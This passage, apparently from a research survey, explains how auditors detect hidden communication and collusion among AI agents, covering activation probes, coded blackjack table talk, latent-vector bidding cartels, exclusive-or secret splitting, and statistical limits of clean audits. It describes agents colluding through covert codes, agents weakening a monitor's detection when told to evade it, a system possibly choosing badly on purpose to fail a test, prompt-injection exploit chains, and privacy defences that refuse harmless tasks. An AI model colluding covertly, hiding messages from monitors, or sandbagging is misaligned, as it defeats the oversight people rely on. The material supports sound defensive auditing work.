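The partner-outsider test uses another instance of the partner's model as the outsider. If their shared weights contain the convention, both will react to the paraphrase, and the gap between their reactions will shrink, making the convention harder to detect. Denamganaï proposes adding other outsiders to find the convention's source. If the gap disappears when the outsider receives a summary of the pair's past exchanges, the convention probably came from those exchanges. If the gap grows when the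 outsider is a model from another provider, shared weights are a likely cause, although that model might also react differently to the paraphrase for reasons unrelated to a code. Nobody has yet reported results from this version of the test.

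## Signs of hidden content in the agents' internal activations

A model that hides information in an ordinary-looking message has to select the information and encode it in the wording, and the model that reads the message has to decode it. These computations should leave traces in both models' activations, so an auditor with access to the activations can look for hidden content there even when a secure code leaves no sign of it in the text.

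Suppose a camera module signals the state of a loading dock by writing cheerfully when the dock is free and curtly when it is occupied. A concealment probe, which predicts whether the module is hiding something, could flag all of these messages without revealing anything about the dock. A content probe predicts a declared variable, here the state of the dock. But it would also succeed on an honest camera module that never mentions the dock, because the module's activations encode the dock's state whether or not its messages convey it.

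### Training on committees

The main experiments on groups of agents test for concealment. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HELIOS, a statistical framework that treats a probe on each agent as a sensor and combines the readings, and NARCBench, a benchmark to test it.

The training data come from simulated committees of four language-model agents. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will receive a liver. Two members have secret instructions to favour the patient with the weaker medical case, because a major donor wants that outcome. They agree on tactics in a private channel, and then all four members debate for three rounds and vote. Of 50 such scenarios, Rose and colleagues kept the 36 in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

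A linear probe was trained to distinguish colluders from honest members of the same committees. It scores each new agent by its activations at the end of a message, and a higher score means the agent looks more like a colluder.

Rose and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier probe studies, but applied to whole runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it.

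### Combining the agents' scores

The auditor doesn't know which agents are colluding, or how many. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 11 for four agents and 247 for eight. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of reducing the agents' readings to one number.

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
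- Asymmetry Probe gives a small classifier the scores' mean, variance and range, along with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their full activation vectors and trains a classifier on the result.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activation vectors are to one another.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split can rank two runs differently. If the scores in the first run are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the peak is 4 and the split is 2. If the scores in the second are 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, the peak and the split are both 2.5. Peak Suspicion then ranks the first run as more suspicious, while Deception Split ranks the second as more suspicious.

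When an auditor knows exactly how likely any set of scores is with and without collusion, the best test compares the two likelihoods. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test detects more collusion at the same false-alarm rate. But the best test depends on who is colluding. Suppose honest scores are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, and collusion raises each colluder's score by the same amount. The best test for collusion between agents 1 and 2 adds their scores, and the best test for agents 3 and 4 adds theirs, so no single test is best for both pairs. For the general problem, where scores may be neither independent nor bell-shaped, Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group and signal strength, and they doubt that one exists.

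The auditor must also choose how to combine each agent's scores over time. If agents collude rarely but produce a strong signal when they do, the auditor should use each agent's highest score over the run. If they collude most of the time but produce a weak signal, adding up the scores works better.

### A card game with hidden signals

Rose and colleagues applied the probes without retraining to a game of blackjack to test whether they work outside committees. One colluder, the Counter, learns whether the remaining cards favour the players and hints at this in casual table talk. The other, the Big Player, is supposed to bet more when the cards are favourable. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the count was bad, a question about the game meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark about the table's luck meant it was good.

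The table gives the AUROC on 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

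The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. An auditor who had to choose a method in advance could have done much worse, since Activation Alignment was the best choice for GPT-OSS and the worst for DeepSeek.

Claude Sonnet 5, one of the judge models that read the same table talk, flagged all 40 games when it had no specific warning. After Rose and colleagues gave it examples from the committee task, which the probes had also learned from, it caught 11 of the 20 games with collusion and raised no false alarms. With examples of coded table talk, it caught all 20, again without false alarms. The text therefore contained evidence of the codes, which fell far short of the perfect security that would defeat any text monitor. The probes had the advantage of needing no examples from the card game.

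An alarm in this game didn't show that communication had succeeded, because the near-perfect alarm also detected failed attempts. The correlation between the Big Player's bets and the count averaged 0.42 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 across games, so in some games the count evidently didn't guide the bets as planned. Rose and colleagues kept those games because a manual check found that the colluders were still trying to use their code.

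Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations. For Llama, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38 per cent of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That false-alarm rate is hard to measure because, as Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, there were at most 36 honest runs, so a limit of 1 per cent allows no false alarms at all.

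HELIOS can accumulate weak evidence of collusion over a long run. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no collusion. The chance that the score ever reaches 100 in a run without collusion is then at most 1 per cent, however often the auditor checks. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work.

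### Instructions to collude and decisions to collude

In NARCBench, the colluders' prompts contain instructions to collude and the honest agents' prompts don't, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts and gave every committee member the same final request. They also confirmed that a probe couldn't separate two random halves of the honest agents. But none of these precautions shows how the probe would respond to an honest agent that had received the instructions.

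In Mohsin and Rahman's version of the committee task, some agents received the same instructions as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.46 for distinguishing colluders from refusers, no better than guessing.

A stronger probe, whose honest training examples included refusers, scored 1.00. Its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and recomputed the activations. The drop was smaller with two other models and on a code-review task, where the scores were 0.75 to 0.80. Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop.

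To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to take part. A probe trained on those choices separated agents that colluded from those that refused in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. With the instructions removed, it still separated the original two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. However, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best version of this probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts.

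The published probes mostly detect a self-related variable, namely whether an agent has instructions to collude. This is useful when the auditor can't see the instructions, for example because an attacker hid them in a document. The stronger probe also detected agents that had no such instructions but had learned to collude through extra training, with an AUROC of 0.995. It may have been responding to a collusive goal or to some other trace of that training.

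### Collusion without instructions

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. In one environment, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. Sometimes they accepted it anyway. The researchers counted at least one agent's behavior as collusive in 229 of 480 rounds. According to a judge model, the agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of those 229.

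The probes transferred poorly. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.728 and Activation Alignment 0.638, while the other three methods were close to 0.5. It is also unclear what the probes should have detected. Rose and colleagues say that some agents may have just shown poor judgement. The count also requires only one misbehaving agent, while their definition of collusion requires at least two that have communicated. In the 227 transcripts that don't mention coordination, the agents may have hidden it or may not have coordinated at all.

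Mohsin and Rahman's stronger probe did no better on another set of uninstructed episodes, with an AUROC of 0.50. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on the same episodes because the agents had discussed their collusion openly. Training on instructed collusion is therefore a doubtful way to detect conventions that modules develop by themselves, and auditors still have reason to read the text.

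### Agents that know about the monitor

A module that knows about the probes might change its internal states as well as its messages. Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes trained on NARCBench's committees. According to Rose and colleagues, the probes still ranked colluding runs above honest ones about as well as before, but the share of colluding runs they detected at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

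These findings are compatible. If a warning lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but fewer colluders exceed the old threshold. Mohsin and Rahman saw much the same pattern. Their monitor caught 87 per cent of attempts normally, 71 per cent when all agents knew about it, and 55 per cent when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms fell almost to zero, and resetting the threshold restored much of the lost detection. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using honest runs in which the agents received the same warning.

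These agents tried to evade the monitor only because a prompt told them to. Agents trained against a probe might learn to change the ranking too.

### Latent messages between bidders

A text monitor cannot read latent messages. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) studied these messages in a simulated auction where one bidder's hidden state could enter another bidder's input as a vector. Members of a cartel aimed to keep bids low. In their attack, the researchers replaced the vector with a fixed code they had optimised to make the lowest bid more likely. They also told the receiving bidder to expect a private state and infer the strategy behind it.

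Their monitor applies three checks in order, with thresholds set from neutral messages alone.

1. It measures how unusual the vectors are compared with those in neutral exchanges.
2. It compares the receiver's bid probabilities with those from a matched run in which the message was blocked or neutral. The score rises if the expected bid falls or the probabilities change in any other way.
3. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a small number of features, to look for features that are rare or absent in neutral messages.

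The average AUROC was 0.993 when the sender and receiver were the same model. It was 0.854 for mixed pairs, which needed an adapter to convert one model's vectors into the other's format. The positive cases included both the latent attack and collusion in which the cartel stated its intentions in public text while the latent vector stayed neutral. The averages therefore don't separately measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages.

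A separate experiment with 25 to 100 bidders counted only the latent attack as positive. The combined monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000, although each setting had only one run with two auction items. The second check scored 1.000 every time, while the first scored between 0.500 and 0.667. One likely reason for the first check's lower scores is that the monitor also recorded vectors that the experimenters had blocked from being delivered. These counted as negative even though they looked just as unusual.

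The check that worked best is a form of message replacement. It requires a matched run for every suspicious message, so an auditor of a live system would have to replay the receiver's decision with a different message. It also measures influence rather than world-model content. The attack used the same code every time, so the code could not give the receiver any information about the item for sale or how its value might change, and it worked more like a command to bid low.

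### From an alarm to the content

An alarm helps an auditor decide where to look. One of Mohsin and Rahman's methods compares every possible group of suspects, and it identified the exact set of colluders before the vote. Another usually raised the alarm in the round when the instructions arrived. Both relied mainly on detecting which agents had the instructions, but this would still narrow a log of thousands of messages to a few senders and times.

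The next step is to declare a variable, most obviously the count in the card game, and test for it. Finding the count in the Big Player's activations would be better evidence than finding it in the Counter's, because the Counter's prompt supplies it. But the Big Player also sees the cards and could work out the count alone. To check for this, the auditor could compare the Big Player with honest players who saw the same cards, then replace the Counter's remark with one from another hand. If the count decoded from the Big Player's activations changes to match the new remark, the remark conveys the count.

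That would confirm one item of content. The same remarks might also carry information about the pit boss, the other players or the monitor, and the auditor would need a separate test for each. An activation oracle could suggest variables to test, though it can produce false reports, as described earlier. A concealment probe can't suggest variables, because it is trained to reduce each agent's activations to a single score for how much the agent resembles a colluder.

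All of these methods need access to the models' internals. A company that runs open-weight models has that access, as does a developer testing its own model before release or the provider of a closed model, but a customer who only sends requests and receives text does not. If a system combines modules from several providers, an auditor may be able to monitor only some of them, and could lack access to the sender or the receiver. Even with full access, each model needs its own probe, and Activation Alignment can't directly compare vectors of different lengths.

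## Content that exists only across several messages

Most of the tests described so far examine one message, or one agent's activations, at a time. They can miss joint content, which is information that several messages contain together but none contains alone.

The simplest example has a secret bit s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender flips a fair coin and sends the result, a bit r, as the first message. The second message is r ⊕ s, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

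| r | s | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. If a reader sees only that the second message is 1, the middle two rows remain possible, and s is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The first message is just a coin flip. In symbols,

I(S; M₁) = 0, I(S; M₂) = 0, I(S; M₁, M₂) = 1.

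Anyone with both messages can recover s by checking whether they differ. A single message contains no information about s, so even unlimited computing power could not recover it, though it could have recovered the answer from the RSA message about the locked door. A sender can spread the bit over a hundred messages in the same way, so that any ninety-nine of them reveal nothing about it.

### Which tests find the secret bit

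A linear probe on both messages can miss content that exists only in their combination. In the earlier example, where a dock is occupied exactly when two numbers match, the linear probe with the lowest log loss does no better than chance, while a small nonlinear probe that can multiply the messages is always right. The linear probe fails because its scores for the two matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to the same total as its scores for the two differing pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear probe's accuracy can still look better than chance, because a rule that predicts a mismatch whenever m₁ + m₂ is above 0.5 gets three of the four pairs right.

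Some collusion monitors combine separate probe scores, but this doesn't help if each probe has already reduced its message to a prediction of s, because that prediction is always 0.5. The conditional measure of usable information detects the secret because the second message provides a full bit about s once the first is known. The reverse is also true, so an auditor can't attribute the leak to either message alone.

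Message replacement also works if the receiver uses the secret. Swapping either message for one from another example lowers the receiver's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent. But replacing one message can miss a fact that two messages both state, because the receiver can still get it from the other. If a camera and a weight sensor both report that the dock is occupied, replacing one report may change nothing. An auditor should therefore replace messages both singly and in groups.

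The number of possible groups of messages is a practical obstacle. A log of 63,000 messages, about the size of the Hugging Face board, contains almost two billion pairs. A search can reasonably start with messages that the same module receives or can read from memory, since only a reader with all the pieces can combine them. Anyone with access to the audit log is also such a reader, and the log may bring together information that the designers had kept in separate modules.

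### Synergy

In information theory, the secret bit is a standard example of synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two sources reveal about a variable into four parts:

I(S; M₁, M₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic.

Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information requires both. To measure redundancy, Williams and Beer take each possible value of S, find the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, and average the results. They then get the unique and synergistic information by subtraction. For the secret bit, all of the 1 bit is synergistic.

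Most real messages mix redundant, unique and synergistic information. Suppose a forklift is equally likely to be in bay A, B or C. One message says whether it is in A, and another says whether it is in B. Each message alone provides 0.918 bits about its location, and together they provide 1.585. Williams and Beer split an equivalent example into 0.585 redundant bits, 0.333 unique bits from each message, and 0.333 synergistic bits. The synergy arises because it takes both messages to confirm that the forklift is in C.

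Researchers still disagree about how to measure redundancy and synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture redundancy. Suppose two docks are each equally likely to be occupied or free, independently of each other, and each of two messages reports on a different dock. The messages share no information, but the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy about the pair of docks. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) says that with three sources, even finding a decomposition with no negative parts is surprisingly difficult.

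An older measure avoids the choice of formula by subtracting the information each message provides alone from the information the pair provides. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that this difference equals synergy minus redundancy. It is +1 for the secret bit but −0.252 for the forklift, even though the forklift messages also contain some synergy. A positive result is therefore evidence of joint content, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. For an audit, it is usually enough to report how well a reader predicts the declared variable from each message alone and from the group.

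### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a related idea that doesn't use probabilities. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi say that a group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every situation that all the members consider possible. If one person knows that a parcel is in either the van or the office, and another knows that it isn't in the van, they have distributed knowledge that it is in the office.

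The secret bit works the same way. Suppose the first message is 0 and the second is 1. A module that has only the first can't rule out the top two rows of the table, and a module that has only the second can't rule out the middle two. The only row that neither module can rule out is the one where r is 0 and s is 1, so the two modules have distributed knowledge that s is 1.

The definition of distributed knowledge has two limits for auditing. First, a report that is right nine times in ten rules out no possibilities, so it adds no distributed knowledge, even though it could greatly improve a prediction. Second, the definition doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what follows from the combined facts, which could be more than any module in the system can do.

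### When nobody is hiding anything

Joint content can arise from ordinary record-keeping. Suppose a shop has two customers, John and Mary, and numbers them 1 and 2 at random. Exactly one of them bought a blood-pressure monitor, and each is equally likely to be the buyer. One module reports that John is customer 1, and another reports that customer 1 bought the monitor. Neither message alone changes the odds that John was the buyer, but together they identify him. The customer number serves as the random bit, although the shop introduced it only for convenience.

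Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a larger version of this problem. They divided records among agents, so one agent might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. In their example, the combined records suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. This inference is plausible but not certain, since John may have bought the monitoring equipment for someone else.

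A questioning agent then tried to collect the pieces. It succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the sensitive cases when the other agents simply reasoned step by step before answering. The experimenters had given it a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order, so this rate is close to an upper limit and is weak evidence of how often an agent would find such a combination by itself.

Patil and colleagues also tried two defences. When each agent considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, the agents blocked 89 to 97 per cent of sensitive queries, but success on harmless tasks fell to between 53 and 62 per cent. When the agents shared their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86 to 90 per cent and completed 66 to 70 per cent of the harmless tasks. The second defence therefore reduced unnecessary refusals compared with the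 first. This reduction matters because useful work also depends on combining facts, and a rule against all joint content would stop the system from functioning.

Limits on each agent's output don't solve the problem of content spread across several messages. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that even if a rule caps the mutual information between each agent's output and that agent's own sensitive data, a chain of agents can comply at every step and still leak considerably more as a whole. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes inference, which uses a single response, from composition, which needs two or more. It describes composition as the privacy problem that controls on individual steps address least.

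### Evidence divided among specialists

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested whether a group of language-model agents could answer questions when no specialist had all the evidence. They used 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark that gives some information to everyone and each remaining piece to exactly one specialist. A coordinator answered from the specialists' short written statements or from their key-value caches. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the answer key when every agent ran on Qwen3-4B.

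| Source of the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Individual specialists | 20.2% |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 18.5% |
| One model with all the evidence in its prompt | 27.7% |
| Coordinator with short texts | 23.1% |
| Coordinator with caches | 33.8% |

Voting didn't help, which makes sense because a vote combines the specialists' conclusions but not their evidence. The coordinator answered only seven more questions correctly with caches than with text, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +23.1 points. Larger tests also favour caches. On 7,405 questions from another benchmark, HotPotQA, the same model scored 45.0 per cent with caches and 24.4 per cent with text. But the caches included everything the specialists had read, while the texts were brief, so testing whether caches convey anything that text can't would require the specialists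 to write out their evidence in full.

Brito and Baquero reran the coordinator with every subset of specialists to see whether particular ones mattered. Removing one specialist turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 10 of the 21 questions that the coordinator answered correctly from caches in this run, and for 7 of the 16 it answered correctly from text. These answers depended on a specialist's contribution, but that contribution could have been enough by itself. Evidence of joint content would require questions that the group answers correctly but each specialist alone gets wrong. An auditor would also need to control for chance, because a model that is usually wrong may change its answer after almost any change to its input.

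### Chains of plausible steps

Manifund's *Systematic Probing of Exploit Chains and Governance (SPEC-GAP)* describes a related failure, the exploit chain, in which each agent's step appears reasonable but the steps together lead to an unsafe outcome. For example, one agent might retrieve a document containing planted instructions, another summarise it, and a third act on the summary. The project plans to run such chains through a planner, a worker, a forwarder and an executor, and to train probes to find the step where the system was compromised.

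Its first results, from 2026, are weak and don't yet test such chains. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 prompts from Rose and colleagues' committee benchmark, half with instructions to collude, and trained linear probes on the model's activations. The probes' AUROC was 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the layer, and 0.55 to 0.63 on committee scenarios absent from training. Each of those scenarios had only four prompts, so the scores varied widely between them.

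The probes scored low even though the information was available in a single input. Each prompt contained its own instructions, and a classifier that used only the words of the prompt separated the two groups clearly. These low scores therefore don't show that the information existed only across several agents. Possible reasons for them include the small model, the small dataset, and reading activations only at the final token. Some agents told to collude may also have behaved no differently.

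The next phase should be more informative because the team has designed matched runs with and without the planted instructions, and will count an attack as successful only if the executor acts unsafely without having seen those instructions directly. High probe scores would still need checking. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that probes for planted instructions have reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in long conversations, but finds that they partly rely on shortcuts, such as how much text the agent has just read.

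Another approach, proposed by Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Input Guardrails*, is to join fragments of activity from different agents into continuous sequences and analyse those. This suits attacks whose steps visibly follow from one another. It would not by itself find the secret bit, because putting two random-looking messages side by side doesn't reveal how to combine them.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

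An auditor can also test what a system does as a whole. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this approach by proving that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover the model from the agent's choices.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules of change stay the same. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also be competent: for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The estimate P̂ of each transition probability P(s′ | s, a), written here as P, then satisfies

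|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot's left turn succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter asks it to make 50 left turns, aiming for either at most k successes or more than k, and to indicate its choice by its first action. When k is small, the robot should choose more than k successes, and when k is large, at most k. A perfect robot switches at around k = 35, which gives an estimated success rate of 35/50, or 0.7. These goals have 101 steps, so if δ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 0.07.

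The error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals, but estimates for very rare events can still have large relative errors. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents pursuing only the immediate result of their next action carry no information about these probabilities. A thermostat-like module could therefore do its job perfectly without containing a world model in this sense.

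They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's assumptions may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. The second extension depends on the goals referring to the true state of the environment, which means an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the true probabilities.

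### A system of modules as one agent

Richens and colleagues define an agent as anything that takes a goal and a history and returns an action, regardless of its architecture. A system of modules fits that definition if the auditor draws the boundary around all of them. The theorem should then apply to the whole system, provided it meets the theorem's assumptions, even if no single module does. This is an inference from the definition, since Richens and colleagues don't discuss modular systems.

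An extreme example based on exclusive-or shows how little individual modules might reveal about the whole system. Suppose a robot has two possible actions, coded as 0 and 1, and one module stores a random bit for every combination of goal and history. A second module stores the exclusive-or of each of those bits with the best action. A third module compares the two bits and acts on the result. The robot always chooses the best action, so the procedure recovers the environment's probabilities from its behaviour. Yet each table alone is random, and the third module only compares bits. No real system would have such tables, but the example shows that we can't conclude that a system lacks a world model just because each of its modules lacks one.

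The system's boundary matters because, if the system consults an outside database or a human operator, part of the recovered model may belong to them. The requirement of broad competence is also hard to meet. A warehouse system that accepts only delivery requests may never have to make the choices that the proof relies on, so the theorem neither implies nor rules out that it contains a model of the building.

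### Testing the whole system alongside its messages

An auditor could test whether the delivery system that combines camera reports with calendar entries can predict an employee's movements. The auditor would ask it to choose between finding her in the meeting room on at least k of the next 20 mornings and finding her there on fewer than k. The value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of how often it predicts she will be there. The auditor can then repeat the question after replacing only the camera reports, only the calendar entries, and both. If replacing either source makes the estimate much worse, and neither source alone supports a good estimate, the system is using joint content.

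This test doesn't require the auditor to decode the messages, so it can work when they are latent or when the important content is spread across several of them. It also needs no access to the models' internals. Unlike the test, reading the messages can show where the information came from and suggest variables that nobody thought to test.

If every broadly capable agent contains a world model, as the theorem implies, finding one in the system as a whole isn't a sign that anything is wrong. But an auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a delivery system can predict a particular employee's habits. The answer depends on which variables the system's goals and messages involve.

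The number of choices the test requires is a more serious difficulty. Even the small environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and estimating each one requires a series of choices. In a real building, an auditor could test only a short list of declared variables. The auditor would also need to run the choices in a simulation, or stop the system after its first action, to keep the test from having real effects.

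A poor result is also hard to interpret. The system may contain the knowledge but plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, a probe might find knowledge that their procedure misses. The system might also recognise the test and choose badly on purpose. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent is competent at the goals it receives.

The procedure can also overlook false beliefs, because the theorem concerns how the environment really works. The agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on a belief about a scoring program that didn't exist, so their choices would not have reliably shown how the real one worked. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model, whether or not it is correct, if the agent acts consistently on it. This condition is hard for a group of modules to meet, since different modules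 may act on different beliefs.

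## What a clean audit rules out

Suppose an auditor applies the tests described so far to 1,000 messages from the warehouse system and finds nothing. It is tempting to conclude that no world-model content passes between the modules, but that conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The auditor captured every channel between the modules.
2. The sampled messages represent the ones the system sends in deployment.
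3. The declared variables cover everything that matters.
4. The auditor's readers are at least as strong as any receiver.
5. The auditor examined messages jointly as well as separately.
6. The auditor knows how often the tests find content that is there.

### Channels, samples, variables and groups

A log of authorised channels would have missed the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A warehouse log could miss more mundane channels. Two modules might both write to a shared calendar, or the planner might learn something from how long the camera module takes to answer. The best fix is to list every file, service and memory that one module can write to and another can read. Developers can then block the channels that the job doesn't require, and the auditor can check the message log against a separate record of each module's actions.

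A sample can misrepresent deployment if it contains few messages from unusual conditions. For example, the planner may need the camera's report only when its own dock sensor fails. If the sensor is down 1 per cent of the time, a random sample of 1,000 messages will include only about ten from those periods. The auditor should sample more messages from such periods, simulate failures that haven't happened yet, and repeat the audit whenever someone changes a model, a prompt or a connection.

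No list of declared variables can be complete, as the Hugging Face agents' false belief about their scorer showed. Reading a random sample of text messages, or reconstructing the text behind embeddings, can suggest variables to add. Replacing whole messages also helps because it doesn't require a declared variable, though the result applies only to the receiver and tasks tested.

Testing messages one at a time misses content that is only present in several messages together, such as the secret bit split with exclusive-or. Developers can reduce the number of message groups that need testing by limiting the receiver's memory. A receiver that deletes its messages after every task can't combine messages from different tasks.

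### Why the auditor's readers may be too weak

The premise about reader strength is the hardest to establish. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, adding readers to a class can lower the smallest average loss the class achieves, but can't raise it. So if the auditor's class V includes every function that the receiver's class R can compute, then

H_V(X | M) ≤ H_R(X | M).

The receiver can't predict the variable X from the message M better than the auditor's best reader can. This is guaranteed only if the auditor's readers can compute every function that the receiver can.

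The relevant receiver is also more than a single module, because other modules may later read the message or something computed from it. Processing can't raise mutual information, but it can raise usable information, as decrypting the message about the locked door did. This can happen even when nothing is encrypted. Xu and colleagues point out that computing features from an image adds no mutual information about what the image shows, but lets a much simpler reader predict it.

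Suppose a camera module forwards raw pixels, and a linear probe can't recover a worker's location from them. Two steps later, a vision module turns the same pixels into a vector from which a linear probe easily recovers her location. The first probe correctly showed that a linear reader can't locate the worker from the pixels, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the whole system can't. Similarly, a model that someone connects next year may be able to read a stored log that today's readers can't.

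An auditor can't judge a reader's strength just by counting what it knows. In Anwar and colleagues' coded coin problems, two comparison readers each lacked two of the code words. One missed 29 per cent of the benefit the intended reader got, and the other missed 70 per cent. The reader that did better had been trained on a smaller version of the same code, which may have helped it work out the rest.

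The best available repair is to use a copy of the receiver as one of the readers, giving it the same memory and background information as the original and training it to report the declared variable. Comparing readers of increasing strength also helps. If a linear probe, a small nonlinear probe and the trained copy extract 0.00, 0.02 and 0.02 bits, the results seem to be levelling off, but if the copy extracts 0.30 bits instead, a stronger reader might well find more. Testing the outputs of later modules can reveal content that processing has made easier to read. None of these methods helps against a perfectly secure steganographic code if the auditor has neither the secret nor access to a receiver that has it.

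Proving that a class of readers can extract almost nothing takes many messages, even when the class is simple and fully specified. Xu and colleagues' sampling theorem limits the error in both directions, so it can support a claim that usable information is low. For their class of weighted-sum readers, with messages, labels and weights scaled to a length of at most 1, the formula limits the error to 1.58 bits with 1,000 messages at 95 per cent confidence. No reader in this class can extract more than 0.72 bits, so that limit rules nothing out. With a million messages, the limit falls to 0.05 bits. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

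### What no hits in 1,000 messages means

Let p be the share of messages that carry the content and d the share of those that the tests catch. If the auditor chooses n messages at random, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d.

| Detection rate | Upper limit on p after 1,000 messages with no hits |
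|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% |
| 55% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 2.99% |
| Unknown | No limit |

The 55 per cent matches the detection rate of the judge that caught 11 of 20 blackjack games with coded table talk. The judge read whole games, so its rate strictly applies to games, not to single messages. With only 20 games, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is 32 to 77 per cent. If the auditor allows for this uncertainty as well as for an unlucky sample, the limit rises from 0.54 to about 1.2 per cent.

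Even with a perfect detector, the limit of 0.3 per cent allows up to about 190 leaks in a log of 63,000 messages, and one may be enough to reveal an address. To lower the limit to 0.01 per cent, a perfect detector would have to find nothing in about 30,000 messages.

The calculation treats each message as an independent draw from the same population. For the ten messages from periods when the dock sensor had failed, finding no hits gives an upper limit of 26 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. The limit is also 26 per cent if the 1,000 messages come from ten runs and each run contains the content throughout or not at all, because the auditor has then effectively sampled ten runs.

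To measure the detection rate, a colleague can plant messages with known content in the log without telling the reviewers where they are. The measurement has to cover the whole procedure. If a judge flags 80 per cent of the planted messages and human reviewers confirm 90 per cent of those, the detection rate is 72 per cent.

That rate applies only to content like the planted examples. Tests that catch every code in a message's formatting may miss every code carried by its meaning. For a kind of code the auditor never tried, d could be zero, so no number of clean messages sets a limit on how common it is. Planting a wider variety of codes reduces this problem, but auditors can only plant codes that someone has thought of.

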